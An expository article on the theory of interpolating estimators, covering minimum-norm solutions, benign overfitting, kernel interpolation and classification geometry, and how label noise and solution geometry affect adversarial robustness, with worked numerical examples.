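# Robustness of estimators that fit their training data exactly, and the geometry of their solutions

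## Exact fitting, minimum-norm solutions and adversarial risk

In statistics and machine learning, an estimator is a function that a training procedure fits to examples, each of which pairs an input (an image, a row of measurements) with a label (a category, a number). An interpolating estimator, or interpolator, has zero error on every training example. Textbooks long presented such a fit as the standard picture of overfitting, but practitioners routinely train large neural networks until the training error is zero or close to it, and the networks still predict well on new data from the same source. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2016 experiment in which standard networks fitted their training data exactly even after the experimenters had replaced the labels with random ones. A perfect fit is therefore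 not, by itself, evidence that a network has learned anything useful.

The same networks are also fragile, because altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change their output. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. They disagree about whether exact fitting causes the fragility. Some blame the noise that an exact fit absorbs, others the geometry of the particular solution that training reaches, and others a shortage of parameters. Much of the theory concerns linear regression, where the disputed quantities have explicit formulas.

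### Why exact fits are not unique

A linear model predicts a number from an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates as the inner product $x^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of $d$ adjustable parameters. If the $n$ training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$ and their labels form a vector $y$, the model interpolates when $X\theta = y$. The usual assumption is that $y_i = x_i^\top\theta^* + \xi_i$, where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter vector and $\xi_i$ is noise, the part of the label that the true function does not determine. An exact fit therefore reproduces the noise as well as the signal $x_i^\top\theta^*$.

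A model with more parameters than training examples is overparameterized, and in general infinitely many parameter vectors fit its data exactly. For example, suppose a linear model has two parameters, $(a, b)$, and a single training example with input $(2, 1)$ and label 10. The model fits exactly whenever $2a + b = 10$, which is the equation of a line in the plane. The vectors $(4, 2)$, $(5, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$ all lie on this line, so the training data give no reason to prefer one over another, yet at the new input $(0, 1)$ they predict 2, 0 and 10.

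The definition also applies to nonlinear functions. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) allow any function $f$ that satisfies $|f(x_i) - y_i| \le \delta$ at every training example. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives exact interpolation, and a small positive $\delta$ covers networks whose training error is close to zero.

### The minimum-norm interpolator

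Most of the theory studies the minimum-norm interpolator, the exact fit whose parameter vector has the smallest Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). In the example it is $(4, 2)$, the point on the line closest to the origin. Its length is $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, compared with 5 for $(5, 0)$ and 10 for $(0, 10)$.

In general, when no training input is a linear combination of the others, the minimum-norm interpolator is

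$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

The shortest exact fit $\hat\theta$ must be a linear combination of the training inputs, $\hat\theta = X^\top a$ for some vector $a$ of $n$ weights, because any component perpendicular to all the training inputs would add length without changing the training predictions. Substituting this into $X\hat\theta = y$ gives $XX^\top a = y$. Solving for $a$ and putting the result back into $\hat\theta = X^\top a$ gives the formula. In the example, $XX^\top = 2^2 + 1^2 = 5$, so the weight is $10/5 = 2$ and $\hat\theta$ is twice the training input.

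Ridge regression is an older method that does not fit exactly. It minimizes the average squared training error plus a penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \arg\min_\theta\ \tfrac{1}{n}\|y - X\theta\|^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|^2 = X^\top (XX^\top + n\lambda I)^{-1} y .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ shrinks the solution and leaves some training error. With $\lambda = 1$, the solution in the example is $(3.33, 1.67)$, which predicts 8.33 on the training input instead of 10. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the prediction rises to 9.80. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution tends to the minimum-norm interpolator, $(4, 2)$, which many papers therefore call the ridgeless estimator. Varying $\lambda$ gives a natural way to compare the exact fit with fits that leave some training error.

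Nobody has to ask for the shortest solution explicitly. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, starts from some parameter vector and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the squared error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + t\,X^\top(y - X\theta),$$

where $t$ is the step size. Each step adds a linear combination of the training inputs, weighted by the current errors. If the algorithm starts at zero, every later iterate therefore lies in the training span, the set of all linear combinations of the training inputs. Hastie and colleagues use this fact in a three-line proof. With a small enough step size the iterates converge to a solution with the least possible training error, that solution must lie in the training span, and only one such solution does, namely the minimum-norm one. In the example with $t = 0.1$, the iterates are $(2, 1)$, $(3, 1.5)$, $(3.5, 1.75)$ and so on, each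 step halving the distance to $(4, 2)$.

Which exact fit a training method reaches depends on its starting point and on the algorithm. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, point out that gradient descent from an arbitrary start converges to the exact fit closest to that start. In the example, starting from $(0, 5)$ leads to $(2, 6)$, an exact fit of length 6.3. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, note that Adam, an optimizer in wide use for neural networks, is known in various regimes to reach the exact fit whose largest coordinate is smallest, which in the example is $(10/3, 10/3)$. The tendency of a training method towards one solution among many is called implicit bias. Results about the minimum-norm interpolator cover one implicit bias, although it is the best understood.

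Training can move the parameters of a very wide neural network so little from their random starting values that the network behaves like a model linear in the change of its parameters, although it is still nonlinear in its input. This is the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. The gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters then take the place of the input $x$, and gradient descent again converges to a minimum-norm solution, now for the change in the parameters. Hastie and colleagues note that the correspondence is limited because ordinary networks also learn their features during training, whereas a linear model's features are fixed.

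### Standard and adversarial risk

Standard risk is the expected squared distance between the estimator and the true function on a fresh, unaltered test input. For a linear model it is

$$R_{\text{std}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(x^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^*)^2\big].$$

The comparison is with the true function and not with a noisy test label, so a perfect estimator has standard risk zero. Adversarial risk allows an opponent to move each test input by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $\alpha$ before the estimator sees it:

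$$R_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\alpha}\big((x+\delta)^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta^*\big)^2\Big].$$

The opponent knows $\hat\theta$ and chooses the worst $\delta$ for each input. With $\alpha = 0$ the two risks coincide.

For linear models the maximum has a simple form, which Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, derive in a remark. Write $e = x^\top(\hat\theta - \theta^*)$ for the error on the unaltered input. Moving the input by $\delta$ changes the prediction by $\delta^\top\hat\theta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this change is at most $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$ in size, and the adversary attains that limit by moving the input along $\hat\theta$ itself, or in the opposite direction, whichever makes the existing error larger. The worst squared error is then

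$$(|e| + \alpha\|\hat\theta\|)^2 = e^2 + 2\alpha\|\hat\theta\|\,|e| + \alpha^2\|\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The middle term is never negative, and since $2uv \le u^2 + v^2$ it is never larger than the sum of the other two. Taking expectations gives

$$S \le R_{\text{adv}} \le 2S, \qquad S = \alpha^2\|\hat\theta\|^2 + R_{\text{std}} .$$

Hao and Zhang also average over the training labels and over a random choice of the true parameter, so their version contains the expected squared length. If the true parameter in the example is $(5, 0)$, the training label is noise-free. At the test input $(1, 1)$ the true value is 5 and the minimum-norm interpolator predicts 6, an error of 1. An adversary with radius $\alpha = 0.5$ adds $0.5 \times 4.47 = 2.24$ to that error, and the squared error becomes 10.5. For this single input $S$ is $5 + 1 = 6$, and 10.5 falls between 6 and 12.

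When an estimator predicts well on unaltered inputs, $R_{\text{std}}$ is small, and the bound implies that adversarial risk equals $\alpha^2\|\hat\theta\|^2$ up to a factor of about two. Hao and Zhang therefore regard the bound as a motivation for ridge regression, which penalizes the length of $\hat\theta$.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. For a linear model under Euclidean perturbations, it equals the length $\|\hat\theta\|$. For a nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant $L$, the upper bound still holds, because an attack of radius $\alpha$ adds at most $\alpha L$ to the error, so adversarial risk is at most $2(\alpha^2L^2 + R_{\text{std}})$. The lower bound fails, because the function may be steepest where test inputs almost never fall. A large Lipschitz constant is therefore decisive evidence that a linear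 model is fragile, but only a reason to suspect that a network is.

### Consistent perturbations

Adversarial risk compares the prediction at the altered input with the true value at the *original* input, even if the alteration has changed the true value. An estimator that equals the truth exactly therefore has adversarial risk $\alpha^2\|\theta^*\|^2$, which is 6.25 in the example. The definition thus counts the true function's correct response to a real change as part of an estimator's fragility.

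Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, avoid this by restricting the adversary to consistent perturbations, which are changes to an input that do not change the true function's value. The typical example is an imperceptible change to a photograph that leaves the correct label unchanged. When the true function is linear, the condition is $\delta^\top\theta^* = 0$, so the adversary may move the input only at right angles to the true parameter. The true function then has zero risk.

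The algebra above still holds if $\|\hat\theta\|$ is replaced by $\|\hat\theta_\perp\|$, where $\hat\theta_\perp$ is the component of $\hat\theta$ perpendicular to $\theta^*$, because a consistent perturbation changes the prediction only through that component. If $\theta^* = (5, 0)$, a consistent adversary of radius 0.5 can move an input only up or down in its second coordinate. The interpolator $(4, 2)$ has a perpendicular component of length 2, so the attack adds 1 to the error on the input $(1, 1)$, and the worst squared error is 4. An adversary of the same radius that can move the input in any direction adds 2.24, which raises the worst squared error to 10.5.

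### Benign overfitting, and the dispute

Overfitting is benign when an estimator fits noisy data exactly and its standard risk still tends to zero as the data grow. The theory for linear regression goes back to *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019; journal version 2020), which established when the minimum-norm interpolator has this property. The answer depends on the variances of the directions of input space, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. In the favourable case, a small number $k$ of high-variance directions carries the signal, and the label noise spreads thinly over a very large number of low-variance directions, where a wrong parameter hardly changes a typical prediction. Up to constants, the noise then contributes $\sigma^2\,(k/n + n/R)$ to the standard risk, where $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $R =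 (\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i)^2 / \sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2$ is the effective number of low-variance directions (their plain count, if their variances are equal). With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, the two terms in brackets are each about $0.01$. With only as many directions as examples, all of equal variance, the noise cannot spread thinly enough and the risk stays above a positive constant. The total variance must also be small compared with $n$, or the fit distorts the signal. Barzilai and Shamir prove that overfitting can fail to be benign for the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute parameter values, even on well-behaved data, so the property also depends on the norm.

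Benign overfitting concerns standard risk, which gives little weight to low-variance directions. A parameter error of size $c$ along a direction of variance $\lambda$ adds $c^2\lambda$ to standard risk, which is negligible when $\lambda$ is tiny. But an adversary can push an input along that direction however little the data vary there, and the error's contribution to the squared length $\|\hat\theta\|^2$ is not scaled down by $\lambda$. Standard risk can therefore vanish while the parameter vector is long. The open question is what makes it long, and in which directions.

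Hao and Zhang attribute the lack of robustness to fitting noise. They prove that under benign overfitting, with noise that is not too small, the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator diverges, and they hold that an exact fit to noiseless data would be robust. Donhauser and colleagues find that, in their setting, the minimum-norm interpolator has a higher robust risk than a ridge estimator that does not fit the labels exactly, even when the labels are noiseless. Hao and Zhang call this effect mild, no larger than the sensitivity of the true function itself. The two papers use different adversaries and different assumptions about the inputs, and Peng and Yang caution that both results depend heavily on the data distribution and on the linear model.

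## The minimum-norm solution as a projection onto the training span

### Splitting the fitted vector into signal and noise

The formula for the minimum-norm interpolator, $\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y$, is linear in the labels. The signal and the noise in the labels therefore pass through it separately, and substituting $y = X\theta^* + \xi$ gives

$$\hat\theta = P\theta^* + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi, \qquad P = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} X .$$

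The matrix $P$ is symmetric, and $P^2 = P$ because the $XX^\top$ in the middle of the product cancels against its inverse, so $P$ is an orthogonal projection. It leaves every vector $X^\top a$ in the training span unchanged and maps every vector perpendicular to all the training inputs to zero. So $P\theta^*$ is the point of the training span closest to the true vector $\theta^*$. The noise term $X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi$ is the minimum-norm interpolator that training would produce if the labels were only noise. Chinot and Lerasle (2020), in *On the robustness of the minimum ℓ2 interpolator*, begin their proofs from this decomposition.

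In the two-parameter example, where the training input is $(2, 1)$ and the true vector is $(5, 0)$, the projection is $(4, 2)$. If noise raises the label from 10 to 11, the noise term is $(0.4, 0.2)$ and the fitted vector becomes $(4.4, 2.2)$.

Since $P\theta^*$ and the remainder $(I-P)\theta^*$ are perpendicular, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|\theta^*\|^2 = \|P\theta^*\|^2 + \|(I-P)\theta^*\|^2 ,$$

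and the projection is never longer than the true vector. In the example the remainder is $(1, -2)$, and $25 = 20 + 5$. Without noise, an adversary who may move an input in any direction can thus change the interpolator's prediction by no more than the same adversary could change the true value, which is the fact behind Hao and Zhang's claim that an exact fit to noiseless data would be robust. But $P\theta^*$ usually points in a different direction from $\theta^*$. It then has a component perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which is open to a consistent adversary.

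Both terms of the decomposition lie in the training span, so a change $\delta$ perpendicular to every training input satisfies $\delta^\top\hat\theta = 0$ and leaves the prediction unchanged. In the example, moving a test input by $(1, -2)$ changes the true value by 5 but does not affect the prediction, with or without label noise. (Gradient descent from a nonzero start can break this property, because it never removes a starting component outside the span.) An adversary therefore gains nothing by moving an input out of the span, and the most damaging direction, $\hat\theta$ itself, is a linear combination of training inputs.

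The length of the noise term follows from the same cancellation:

$$\|X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi\|^2 = \xi^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}XX^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\xi = \xi^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\xi .$$

The inverse gives most weight to noise along the eigenvectors of $XX^\top$ with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvalue close to zero means some combination of the training inputs almost cancels, as happens when two inputs are nearly identical. Suppose the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$ and the noise is $+1$ on the first label and $-1$ on the second. The only vector that reproduces this noise is $(1, -20)$, because a difference of 0.1 between the inputs must produce a difference of 2 between the outputs.

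If the noise is independent of the inputs, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the cross term between signal and noise averages to zero, and the expected squared length of the fitted vector, for given inputs, is

$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\|\hat\theta\|^2 = \|P\theta^*\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big[(XX^\top)^{-1}\big].$$

The projection of the true vector onto the training span can be no longer than the true vector itself. The noise term has no such limit, and its size depends on the noise variance and on how close the training inputs are to being linearly dependent.

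### An example with 250 examples in 1,000 dimensions

Suppose there are 250 training examples and the true vector has length 1. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, meaning that each of their 1,000 coordinates is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The figures below are calculated from the formulas above, not taken from a paper.

Because the inputs are isotropic, the training span is a random 250-dimensional subspace of a 1,000-dimensional space. Projecting any fixed vector onto it preserves, on average, $250/1{,}000$ of the vector's squared length. The projection $P\theta^*$ therefore has an expected squared length of 0.25 and a length of about 0.5. The squared length varies little between training sets, with a standard deviation of about 0.02.

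The component of $P\theta^*$ along the truth is $\theta^{*\top}P\theta^*$, which equals $\|P\theta^*\|^2$ because $P$ is symmetric and equal to its own square, so it is about 0.25 as well. The component perpendicular to the truth has length $\sqrt{0.25 - 0.25^2} \approx 0.433$. The projection therefore makes an angle of about 60 degrees with the true vector, and most of its length lies in directions that do not affect the true function's output.

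An unrestricted adversary of radius $\alpha$ can change the noiseless interpolator's prediction by about $0.5\alpha$ and the true value by $\alpha$. A consistent adversary can change the prediction by $0.433\alpha$ without changing the true value. The same fitted vector therefore looks less sensitive than the truth under the first adversary and more sensitive under the second.

The expected value of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$ is the identity matrix divided by $d - n - 1$, a standard result for Gaussian matrices, so the expected squared length of the noise term is $\sigma^2 \times 250/749 \approx 0.33\sigma^2$. The noise term's direction is random, so only about a thousandth of that squared length falls along the truth, and a consistent adversary can use nearly all the rest. The noise term contributes as much to the squared perpendicular component as the projection does (about 0.19) when $\sigma^2$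 is about 0.56, a little over half the variance of the signal. The fitted vector becomes longer than the truth only when $\sigma^2$ exceeds about 2.25.

The balance changes with the number of dimensions. With the number of examples fixed at 250, the same formulas give:

| Dimensions | Expected squared length of the projection | Its component perpendicular to the truth | Expected squared length of the noise term |
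|---|---|---|---|
| 260 | 0.96 | 0.19 | $27.8\,\sigma^2$ |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | $1.00\,\sigma^2$ |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.43 | $0.33\,\sigma^2$ |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.16 | $0.026\,\sigma^2$ |

With barely more dimensions than examples, the projection recovers nearly all of the true vector, but the noise term is very large because some combination of the inputs almost cancels. Adding dimensions steadily shrinks the noise term. The projection's component perpendicular to the true vector is largest when the span captures half of the true vector's squared length. As more dimensions are added beyond that point, this component shrinks only because the interpolator recovers less and less of the true vector.

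None of these fits is benign. At 1,000 dimensions the standard risk is about $0.75 + 0.33\sigma^2$, compared with 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

### The same projection for kernels

Kernel methods extend the linear theory to nonlinear functions. A kernel $k(x, x')$ is the inner product of two inputs after a fixed map has turned each into a longer, possibly infinite, list of features. Every kernel has its own space of functions, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with an inner product and a norm. The value of a function $f$ in this space at a point $x$ is the inner product $f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot, x)\rangle$, where $k(\cdot, x)$ is the kernel with its second argument fixed at $x$.

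The functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$ now play the part of the training inputs, and the matrix $K$ with entries $k(x_i, x_j)$ that of $XX^\top$. The minimum-norm interpolator is $\hat f = \sum_i a_i\,k(\cdot, x_i)$ with weights $a = K^{-1}y$. A short proof in *Fast approximation by periodic kernel-based lattice-point interpolation with application in uncertainty quantification* (2020) shows that it too is a projection when the labels are noiseless. If $f^*$ is the true function, then

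$$\langle f^* - \hat f,\ k(\cdot, x_i)\rangle = f^*(x_i) - \hat f(x_i) = 0$$

at every training input, because both functions pass through the same training labels. The difference $f^* - \hat f$ is therefore perpendicular to the whole span of the functions $k(\cdot, x_i)$, and Pythagoras' theorem gives $\|\hat f\| \le \|f^*\|$. *Kernel-based Operator Learning* (2026) gives the same inequality for functions with several outputs. Label noise adds a function of squared norm $\xi^\top K^{-1}\xi$, by the same algebra as in the linear case.

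The argument holds only if the true function lies in the RKHS. *General superconvergence for kernel-based approximation* (2025) points out that a strictly positive definite kernel (one for which $K$ is invertible whenever the inputs are distinct) has an interpolant even for a target outside the space. But such a target has no RKHS norm, so the inequality no longer bounds the interpolant's norm, which may grow as training points are added.

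Even a small norm need not mean low sensitivity to the input. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) describes the minimum-norm interpolator as the smoothest function in the space that fits the data, with the norm as the measure of smoothness. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, makes precise what kind of smoothness this is. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to $f(x) - f(x') = \langle f, k(\cdot,x) - k(\cdot,x')\rangle$ gives

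$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|f\|\, d_k(x, x'), \qquad d_k(x,x')^2 = k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x').$$

The norm is thus a Lipschitz constant with respect to the kernel distance $d_k$, not the ordinary distance between inputs. For any pair of points, some function of norm 1 attains the bound. A bounded norm therefore bounds sensitivity to the input exactly when $d_k(x,x') \le C\|x-x'\|$ for some constant $C$.

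The Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2h^2)$ meets this condition with $C = 1/h$. An interpolator of norm 3 therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $3/h$, a bound that is useful for a wide kernel but weakens as $h$ shrinks. The kernel $\min(x, x')$ on the interval from 0 to 1 fails the condition because the distance it induces between $x$ and $x'$ is $\sqrt{|x-x'|}$. Its space contains a function of norm 1 that is flat except for a ramp of width 0.0001, where it rises by 0.01, giving a slope of 100. A narrower ramp can be steeper at the same norm.

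The kernel $\min(x,x')$ illustrates Fiedler's main warning, because it is Lipschitz in each argument but some of its functions are not Lipschitz. He proves that a Lipschitz kernel with constant $L$ guarantees only $|f(x)-f(x')| \le \sqrt{2L}\,\|f\|\sqrt{\|x-x'\|}$, which allows much larger changes in $f$ than a Lipschitz bound would when $x$ and $x'$ are very close. Fiedler also proposes that a kernel's functions are all Lipschitz if the kernel can be written as a sum of products $f_i(x)f_i(x')$ in which all the $f_i$ share one Lipschitz constant. This criterion fails as stated, because $\min(x,x')$ has such an expansion in sine functions with Lipschitz constant $\sqrt2$. The proof bounds a sum of absolute values by the square root of the sum of squares, but that inequality holds only in the opposite direction. The condition on $d_k$ does not depend on that step.

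### Classification: projecting the origin onto an affine span

In binary classification the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, and a linear classifier with parameter vector $w$ uses only the sign of $x^\top w$. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (Tsigler, Chamon and colleagues, 2025) gives a different geometric account of the minimum-norm fit in this setting. Multiplying each training input by its label turns the exact-fit condition $x_i^\top w = y_i$ into $(y_i x_i)^\top w = 1$ for every example.

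The affine span of these signed inputs is the set of their linear combinations whose weights add up to one. For two points it is the line through them, and for three points, in general, the plane through them. Since $w$ has inner product 1 with every signed input, it has inner product 1 with every point of the affine span, and so it is perpendicular to the affine span. The minimum-norm $w$ also lies in the linear span of the inputs. Only one direction in the linear span is perpendicular to the affine span, namely the direction from the origin to the closest point of the affine span. Call that point $\tilde w$; it is the projection of the origin. The inner product of $w$ and $\tilde w$ must be 1, which fixes the length:

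$$w = \frac{\tilde w}{\|\tilde w\|^2}.$$

For example, if the inputs $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 3, 0)$ both have label $+1$, the line through them comes closest to the origin at $(2, 2, 0)$, so $w = (0.25, 0.25, 0)$. If the second label flips to $-1$, the signed inputs are $(3, 1, 0)$ and $(-1, -3, 0)$. The closest point is now $(1, -1, 0)$ and $w = (0.5, -0.5, 0)$, which is twice as long as the earlier solution and perpendicular to it.

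Every training input satisfies $|x_i^\top w| = 1$, so it lies at distance $1/\|w\| = \|\tilde w\|$ from the decision boundary $x^\top w = 0$. The smallest adversarial perturbation that moves a training input to the boundary therefore has length equal to the distance between the origin and the affine span. In the example, flipping one label reduces this distance from 2.83 to 1.41.

Tsigler and colleagues apply the construction to two classes with centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. Each input is $y_i\mu + q_i$, where $q_i$ is its deviation from its class centre. With correct labels, the signed input is $\mu + y_i q_i$, so changing $\mu$ shifts the whole affine span by one vector. A shift parallel to the affine span does not move the closest point, so $\mu$ affects the solution only through its component perpendicular to all the deviations and its component along the solution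 for $\mu = 0$. In the regime they study, the perpendicular component has more influence.

In regression, by contrast, the interpolator keeps the part of $\theta^*$ that lies *inside* the span of the inputs. This is because the inputs in regression serve as measurements of $\theta^*$, whereas in this classification model every input contains $\mu$, and the deviations obscure it.

Flipped labels change the solution to

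$$w = u + c\,w_{\text{clean}},$$

where $w_{\text{clean}}$ is the solution for correct labels, $u$ is a vector perpendicular to it that does not depend on $\mu$, and $c$ is a random factor. If the probability of a flip is $\eta$ and the class centres are close together, $c$ is roughly $1 - 2\eta$. As the centres move apart, $w_{\text{clean}}$ shrinks in inverse proportion to their distance while $u$ stays the same length. The random part of $c$ grows at the same time, until $c\,w_{\text{clean}}$ is about as likely to point against the clean solution as along it. Yet the bound that Tsigler and colleagues prove on the classification error changes little, gaining only one term, from $u$. They have no matching bound in the other direction for flipped labels, and their results concern unaltered test inputs. Within those limits, fitting wrong labels can change the solution vector drastically at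 little cost to ordinary accuracy.

### Altered test inputs and corrupted training labels

Several papers on interpolation use "robustness" to mean resistance to errors in the training labels, which differs from resistance to altered test inputs. Changing the training labels by a vector $\Delta$ changes the fitted vector by $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}\Delta$. Altering a test input by $\delta$ does not change the fitted vector, but changes the prediction at that input by $\delta^\top\hat\theta$. An interpolator trained on corrupted labels can have low standard risk and still be highly sensitive to changes in its test inputs.

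Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, study corrupted labels and make no assumption about the errors $\xi$. These may be random or fixed, or an opponent who sees all the training inputs may choose them. For Gaussian inputs with enough low-variance directions, the minimum-norm interpolator satisfies

$$R_{\text{std}} \le C\left(\frac{\|\xi\|^2}{n} + \|\theta^*\|^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\ge cn}\lambda_i}{n}\right)$$

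with a probability that approaches one exponentially fast in $n$, where $C$ and $c$ are constants and $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the input directions in decreasing order. This recovers an earlier result of Chinot and Lerasle. If an opponent shifts 1 per cent of the labels by 10 units each, the average squared error $\|\xi\|^2/n$ is 1, and the corruption contributes at most a constant to the standard risk however the opponent picks the labels.

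The proof starts from the identity $X(\hat\theta - \theta^*) = \xi$, which holds for any exact fit. The average squared distance between the interpolator and the truth on the training inputs is therefore exactly $\|\xi\|^2/n$. The rest of the proof shows that this distance is not much larger on fresh inputs. The term with $\|\theta^*\|^2$ remains even when every label is correct, as expected, because the projection removes the part of $\theta^*$ outside the training span.

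The general theorem of Chinot and colleagues covers interpolators that minimize other norms. It needs only a mild condition on the inputs, which heavy-tailed distributions can satisfy. For the interpolator with the smallest sum of absolute parameter values, the term that depends on the size of the true parameter vector disappears if that vector has few enough nonzero entries and the inputs are well behaved. This interpolator then recovers the true vector exactly from noiseless labels.

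No method can improve on the term $\|\xi\|^2/n$ by more than a constant factor when the errors are worst-case. Chinot and colleagues prove that if the mean square of the errors can be as large as $\epsilon^2$, then for every estimator there are a true vector and a choice of errors that give a standard risk of at least $\epsilon^2/16$ with probability at least $3/8$. In the proof, the opponent constructs errors with the same distribution as a possible signal, so no estimator can tell from the labels which of the two produced them.

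The guarantee for interpolators looks weak for ordinary random noise, which is easier to handle. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ gives $\|\xi\|^2/n \approx \sigma^2$, so the bound does not shrink as $n$ grows, whereas under benign overfitting the standard risk tends to zero. Chinot and colleagues note that a well-tuned penalty does much better than interpolation in sparse regression. With isotropic inputs, Gaussian noise and $s$ nonzero entries among $d$, the penalized estimator has error of order $\sigma^2 s\log(d/s)/n$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the interpolator. For $s = 10$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 250$, that is about $0.18\sigma^2$ up to constants. They also observe that the interpolator has no penalty to tune and adapts automatically to the size of the errors.

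Worst-case label errors also lengthen the fitted vector more than random ones do. In the example with 250 examples and 1,000 dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$ is about $(\sqrt{1{,}000} - \sqrt{250})^2 = 250$. Errors of total squared size $250\sigma^2$ that lie along the corresponding eigenvector produce a noise term of squared length $\sigma^2$, three times the average for random errors of the same total size.

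Even random noise makes the fitted vector very long when the input variances are very unequal. In the earlier case of benign overfitting, with 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 weak ones, the noise adds only about $0.02\sigma^2$ to the standard risk. Suppose the strong directions each have variance 1 and the weak ones $0.00001$. The weak directions have a total variance of 1, so most eigenvalues of $XX^\top$ are close to 1 and the noise term has a squared length of about $1{,}000\sigma^2$. An adversary of radius 0.1, about 3 per cent of the length of a typical input, then adds at least about $10\sigma^2$ to the expected squared error.

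## The view that fitted noise causes the fragility

Two results provide most of the support for this view. Hao and Zhang show that label noise makes the minimum-norm interpolator arbitrarily sensitive while its standard risk tends to zero. Without assuming a linear model, Peng and Yang show that, in a fixed number of dimensions, noise imposes a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every exact fit, whatever method produced it.

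### Effective ranks and the critical index

Hao and Zhang study linear regression on inputs whose coordinates are independent in a suitable basis, with variances $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$. They describe the directions beyond the first $k$ by two effective ranks:

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

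In the theory of benign overfitting, $R_k$ is the effective number of low-variance directions. The other effective rank, $r_k$, equals $R_k$ when the remaining directions all have the same variance and is smaller otherwise. For instance, 100 directions of variance 1 and 10,000 of variance 0.01 give $r_0 = 200$ and $R_0 \approx 396$.

The critical index $k^*$ is the smallest $k$ for which $r_k \ge bn$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant. It separates the strong directions from the weak ones. The weak directions have total variance $T = \sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i$, and an input's weak part is its component in those directions. When $r_{k^*}$ is a large enough multiple of $n$, the weak parts of the training inputs all have squared length about $T$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the matrix of their inner products is $T$ times the identity, up to constant factors.

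In this notation, overfitting is benign if four quantities tend to zero as $n$ grows. Two, $k^*/n$ and $n/R_{k^*}$, control the noise. The other two concern the signal. They are the signal variance in the weak directions, $\sum_{i>k^*}\lambda_i\theta_i^2$, and the distortion of the signal in the strong directions, $(T/n)^2\sum_{i\le k^*}\theta_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\theta_i$ is the component of $\theta^*$ along direction $i$.

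### Why the fitted vector grows while standard risk vanishes

Hao and Zhang's first theorem assumes benign overfitting and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ much larger than $T/n$, in the sense that $n\sigma^2/T \to \infty$. The minimum-norm interpolator then has

$$R_{\text{std}} \to 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{R_{\text{adv}}}{\alpha^2} \to \infty$$

for every fixed radius $\alpha > 0$. Behind the theorem is a lower bound on the expected squared length,

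$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2 \ge c\,\frac{n\sigma^2}{T},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The noise condition is exactly the condition under which this bound diverges, so the bound is the real content of the theorem. The condition is also mild. If the largest variance stays bounded and the signal in the strong directions does not fade, benign overfitting already forces $T/n$ to zero, and any constant noise variance is enough. Noise that shrinks as the data grow is enough too, provided it shrinks more slowly than $T/n$.

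The bound comes from the corrections needed to fit the noise. To reproduce the noise $\xi_i$ on one label, the interpolator must change its prediction at $x_i$ by $\xi_i$ without changing its predictions at the other training inputs. The weak part $w_i$ of $x_i$ has squared length $T$ and is nearly perpendicular to the other weak parts, so adding the vector $(\xi_i/T)\,w_i$ makes this change almost exactly. This correction has squared length $\xi_i^2/T$. The strong directions can fit only about $k^*$ of the $n$ noise values, so such corrections fit nearly all the noise. Because the corrections are nearly perpendicular, their squared lengths add up to about $n\sigma^2/T$.

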